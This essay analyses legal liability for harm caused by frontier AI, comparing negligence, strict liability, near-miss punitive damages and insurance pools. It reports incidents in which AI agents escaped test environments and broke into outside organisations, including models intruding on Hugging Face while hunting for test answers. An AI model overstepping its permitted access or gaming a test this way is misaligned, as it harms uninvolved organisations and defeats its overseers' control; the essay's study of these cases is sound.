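Executives may feel they have little choice but to join the race to build superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Musk has said he takes part partly because others would build it without him. The paper calls for companies and governments to halt the race together. Competition may explain why a company continues, but it does not mean that the people the company endangers have consented.

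### What the public has said

Most surveys on AI catastrophe ask how likely people think it is. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Among the 1,321 who answered this version of the question, the median was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event gave an average answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question before the event. The average was probably this high in part because people who worry about AI were more likely to attend.

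These figures don't show what risk the respondents would accept. A researcher who puts the chance at 5 per cent may think even 0.1 per cent would be too much, or that a 5 per cent risk is worth taking to cure most diseases.

Other evidence concerns what people want developers to do. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The institute also released a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation.

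The poll suggests that most Americans reject the present race, but it does not show what they would count as proof of safety. One person might demand a risk below 1 in a million, while another might accept 1 in 100. The respondents also came from only one country and did not have to weigh the danger against a much longer life. The surveys about self-driving cars came closer to measuring acceptance, because respondents accepted or rejected specific levels of risk. A similar survey about superintelligence would need to describe the possible gains, the chance of getting them later at lower risk, and how uncertain the estimates are. It would still leave out young children, who have the most years to lose.

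## Who should pay when AI accidents harm outsiders?

If the gains from frontier AI are large enough to cover the losses it causes, then by Bramwell's reasoning the companies that profit can pay for those losses and still come out ahead. They clearly can when the accident is small. Accidents that do more damage than the developer could ever pay for are harder, because no court can collect the difference, and a company that knows this has too little reason to prevent them.

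### The outsiders harmed in 2026

In 2026, while developers were testing or training AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves), some of the agents broke into organisations that were not involved. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". Several of its models had left a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a test (Monroy, 2026, *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*).

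Hugging Face had to investigate and contain the intrusion. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted a full record of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power for researchers building defences, rather than cash. In late July, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither. According to iXBT's *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), Delangue later told CNN that talks were going well and that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for a long lawsuit.

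A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the attack on 29 September. The group argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It accuses the company of failing to control agents that it knew lacked proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

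In June, another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, while researching medical spending. It reached non-public files but, according to OpenAI, no patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

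Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said the company's response "was not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day to review past activity. The Australian government was still considering whether the company had broken the law.

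In July, Anthropic similarly disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency. None of these reports mentions either developer paying an organisation that its agents had entered.

OpenAI could easily afford to pay for harm on this scale, but to win compensation an organisation has to know about the breach, be able to afford a lawsuit, and have suffered a kind of loss that the law recognises. Kwon agreed that the breach in Australia might not have come to light without OpenAI's email.

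### What the injured have to prove

In American law, negligence is the rule that most clearly applies to AI developers. An injured person must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main rule for frontier AI but thinks courts need to extend it.

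Negligence law mostly protects people against physical injury and damage to property. It covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. The cost of investigating a break-in might count as purely financial, so Hugging Face could have struggled in court even with plenty of money for lawyers. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts borrow from other areas of law, such as the criminal law on computer intrusion. A developer would then have a duty to take care that its agents do not do anything that would be a crime if a person did it.

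Carelessness is also hard to prove from outside. Few people understand how a developer tests its models, and many of those who do once worked for the developers or depend on them for access. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a jury infer negligence from the behaviour alone when a system does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. The break-ins of 2026 seem to qualify. The developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful, but California law would bar it from arguing in its defence that the AI had acted autonomously.

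The injured person must then prove that the carelessness caused the harm. Suppose a developer skipped a test that had a three in ten chance of catching the fault. The test would probably have missed it, so under the usual standard of proof the victim recovers nothing. Ramakrishnan reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours a stricter rule, expects this requirement to defeat many claims against AI developers.

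### A legal baseline that moves

American courts apply strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites someone's hand, its owner must pay, however careful he was. Weil argues that courts should also treat creating powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands as abnormally dangerous.

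The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of the law, listed six factors for courts to consider in 1977:

- how high the risk of harm is
- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how far the activity is from being a matter of "common usage"
- whether it is unsuited to the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

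The last factor adds something like Earl's "general good" to the test, because an activity valuable enough to the community may escape strict liability.

The common usage factor makes the legal baseline move. Driving kills far more people than blasting, but so many people drive that courts do not treat it as abnormally dangerous. In 1977 common usage was one of six considerations, but under the institute's 2010 version, no activity in common usage can count as abnormally dangerous. The institute explained that people tend to accept familiar risks and worry about new ones. Starr made a similar assumption about cars, but the protests of the 1920s cast doubt on it.

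Ramakrishnan expects this factor to weaken the case for strict liability as more developers build models with dangerous abilities. An Anthropic co-founder predicted in April 2026 that openly available Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of his company's models within 18 months. If courts then decided that building such models had become common, each developer would owe less to the people it harmed because its competitors had built equally dangerous models.

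Much would depend on whether a court described the activity as using AI or developing it. Hundreds of millions of people use AI, but only a few companies train frontier models. The 1977 version defined common usage as something that most people, or many people in a community, customarily do. Even 50 developers would not meet that definition, so a court that focused on development could still apply strict liability.

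Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, would drop the factor for AI altogether. She argues that people cannot accept a risk they don't know about, and many don't notice when a company uses AI to make decisions about them. She compares AI with aircraft. Flying is common, but under the institute's 1977 summary, operators are strictly liable for damage on the ground, partly because the people below cannot escape the danger. The comparison fits AI accidents that could harm anyone.

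Her main example is software that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, a narrower case. The software had passed over many seriously ill Black patients. Applying the six factors, she thought three suggested that it was abnormally dangerous: the level of risk, the likely harm and the difficulty of eliminating the risk. A court might weigh the factors differently for a frontier model.

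### Should developers pay when outsiders also benefit?

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause, although they collect only part of the benefit. Suppose a model helps small businesses find weaknesses in their software. The help is worth $30 million a year to the businesses and their customers, and the developer earns $2 million from it. A few people use the same help to attack others, causing $10 million in damage.

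Under strict liability, the developer would lose $8 million a year, so it would make the model refuse these requests, even though answering them does $20 million more good than harm. Under negligence, a court could find that offering the service was reasonable. The developer would then continue, and the victims would bear the $10 million in harm.

Weil replies that if the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm through higher prices. In the example, the developer could keep the service going if it raised its income from $2 million to more than $10 million. Whether it could depends on how much of the $30 million goes to the businesses that buy the service rather than to people who pay the developer nothing.

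Weil wants governments to subsidise AI work that brings wide benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would solve the problem. A developer with a large general subsidy would still gain by making its model refuse any request that might lead to a lawsuit. To prevent that, officials would have to subsidise particular answers to particular questions.

His argument gives courts a reason to protect useful services, but it does not show that anyone has repaid the victims. They lose $10 million so that others can gain, much as Losee lost his buildings. Ramakrishnan thinks there is a case for a government fund, separate from lawsuits, that pays people injured by AI. Such a fund could preserve the service without leaving the victims to bear the loss.

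The concern about lost benefits is also much weaker for accidents like those of 2026. The developers were running the agents themselves, and outsiders gained nothing when a test reached their systems. A developer could learn as much from a properly contained test. Strict liability might discourage some useful safety tests, but it would mostly encourage better containment. The case for it is therefore stronger when a developer's own tests or training harm outsiders than when customers misuse a model that many people find helpful.

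Weil also prefers strict liability because he thinks courts in negligence cases would examine a developer's precautions but not its decision to release a system that nobody knows how to make safe. When a driver hits someone, courts similarly ask whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether he needed to make the trip or to drive such a large car.

Ramakrishnan disagrees. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He thinks that courts excuse unnecessary car trips because society accepts the risks of driving, and that society does not accept the release of dangerous AI in the same way. He is probably right about courts today, but this baseline could move too if people became as used to AI accidents as they are to car crashes.

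### When the damage exceeds the developer's assets

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and its system has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss is 1 per cent of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. A court cannot take more than the developer owns, so the developer can expect to pay at most 1 per cent of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. Outsiders bear the other $99.5 billion.

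The developer therefore has little reason to spend money on safety. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk to 0.5 per cent, saving $50 billion in expected damage. The table shows how much the developer would pay for it, assuming that a court applying negligence would always hold the developer liable if it had not taken the precaution and never if it had.

| Rule | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Most the developer would spend on it |
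|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, if the developer could pay in full | $100 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Strict liability, with $50 billion in assets | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Negligence, with $50 billion in assets | $0.5 billion | Nothing | $0.5 billion |

If the precaution costs $0.4 billion, the developer would buy it under negligence but not under strict liability. Ramakrishnan cites this effect in favor of negligence, because a careful company can hope to escape bankruptcy. He adds that strict liability gives a developer no reason to reduce the size of a possible disaster if the developer would go bankrupt either way. For example, reducing the damage from $10 trillion to $1 trillion would save it nothing.

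Negligence has a small advantage. If the precaution costs $1 billion, the developer would not buy it under either rule, although it is worth 50 times its price. Victims also fare worse under negligence, because a developer that had been careful would pay them nothing.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. They would owe punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when a small accident shows that they have been running a much larger risk. In his example, an AI system recruiting people for a drug trial manipulates them into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The developer would pay for their injuries and for the chance that a similar system would have done something far worse.

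How well this works depends on the number of near misses per catastrophe. To charge the developer in the example for the whole risk, courts would have to divide $10 trillion among the near misses. The figures in the last column of the table reflect the $50 billion limit on what the developer can pay in total.

| Near misses for each catastrophe | Damages needed for each near miss | What the developer can expect to pay |
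|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1 trillion | About $5 billion |
| 200 | $50 billion | About $43 billion |
| 1,000 | $10 billion | Nearly $50 billion |

With even ten near misses for each catastrophe, the developer would expect to pay about ten times as much as it would if courts waited for the catastrophe. With 1,000, it could expect to lose almost everything it owned unless it made its system safer. That would be reasonable, since the expected damage is twice what the company is worth. Weil accepts that his proposal would fail if near misses were rare, or if a system behaved well until it could do great harm.

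Courts would also have to estimate a catastrophe that did not happen. The attack on Hugging Face could be a near miss of the kind Weil describes, but Jacobs notes that some security researchers blamed human error in setting up the test. If they are right, the attack may be weaker evidence of what more capable systems would do, and the damages should be lower. Judges may refuse to award such large sums. In 2003 the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's compensation. An award of $10 billion for a near miss that cost its victim $5 million would be 2,000 times the compensation.

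### Insurance, pools and caps

Insurance works well for accidents that happen separately and often enough for an insurer to predict their cost. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes a federal scheme of this kind for physical injuries from AI, including those from self-driving cars, medical software and robots. As in workers' compensation, companies would pay fixed benefits without proof of fault, and victims would give up the right to sue over the same injuries. The family of someone like Elaine Herzberg would not have to show that Uber had been careless.

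Logue's scheme requires that the company be best placed to prevent the harm, that consumers have too little reason to avoid it themselves, and that the remaining risk be insurable. He excludes financial advice, because a market crash hits everyone's investments at once and no insurer can spread the loss. A global AI catastrophe would also be uninsurable. The scheme would not have helped Hugging Face or the Australian government, since nobody was physically injured.

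Insurance also cannot make the developer in the example pay for its whole risk. The premium for full cover would have to be at least $100 billion, twice the company's assets, and no insurer could pay out $10 trillion. A government could still require as much insurance as the market offers, which would get money to the victims of smaller accidents and give insurers a reason to check the developer's precautions before setting a price.

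Henson would add a pool modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents. Each reactor operator buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to $131 million per reactor, which brings the total to over $13 billion. Victims of a serious accident do not have to prove negligence. After Three Mile Island, insurers quickly advanced money to families who had to leave their homes. Claims and legal costs from that accident came to $71 million, which insurance easily covered without contributions from other operators.

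In Henson's version, AI companies would need a licence and basic insurance, and would share larger losses up to a cap. If ten developers each contributed up to $10 billion, the victims in the example could receive up to $100 billion. That is twice what the single bankrupt developer could pay, but only 1 per cent of the $10 trillion in damage. Covering all of it would take the entire assets of 200 developers the size of the bankrupt one.

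A cap also weakens the developer's reason to be careful. If the developer never has to pay more than $10 billion, its expected payment for its own disaster falls from $0.5 billion to $0.1 billion. In a pool, each company pays for the others' accidents, which gives companies a reason to watch one another but also makes careful companies pay for careless ones.

Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than to prevent catastrophe. He adds that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe but have no equivalent rules for frontier AI. Henson could reply that a company's assets limit what victims receive even without a legal cap. That is a good reason for a pool, but not for capping what a company must pay for a disaster it caused while it still has money. Congress chose its original limit on nuclear liability arbitrarily rather than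 basing it on an estimate of the damage, and one senator said the aim was to avoid frightening the country.

### Why the threat of paying is not enough

Ramakrishnan argues that no version of liability can govern frontier AI by itself, because liability can discourage a company from finding out what its systems have done. A developer that investigates its own accidents creates evidence for the people who might sue it, and evidence that it knew of a danger can lead to punitive damages. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing its own records. Weil's proposal could worsen this problem, since a company that reported a near miss might owe billions of dollars for it.

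He also warns that a company that expects to go bankrupt after causing a disaster has little left to lose from a second accident, and may take larger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. A developer in that position might hurry to build a more powerful system.

Ramakrishnan suggests several changes legislatures could consider. A developer that harmed someone would owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the accident, or had not employed independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if their company had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm. This rule would tighten the baseline whenever one company adopted a better safeguard. By contrast, the competitor clauses in some developers' policies let them relax their safeguards when a rival is careless.

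Weil doubts that even these changes would be enough. In 2024 he argued that it might be too early for detailed regulation and that the United States should rely on liability instead. By 2026 he thought dangerous abilities were emerging and that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, with independent experts or officials checking their work. He still considers liability the best tool for most problems AI creates. But if near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring developers to get approval before releasing a system, as drug companies must. A regulator with that power could stop the developer in the example from taking a $10 trillion risk with $50 billion in assets.
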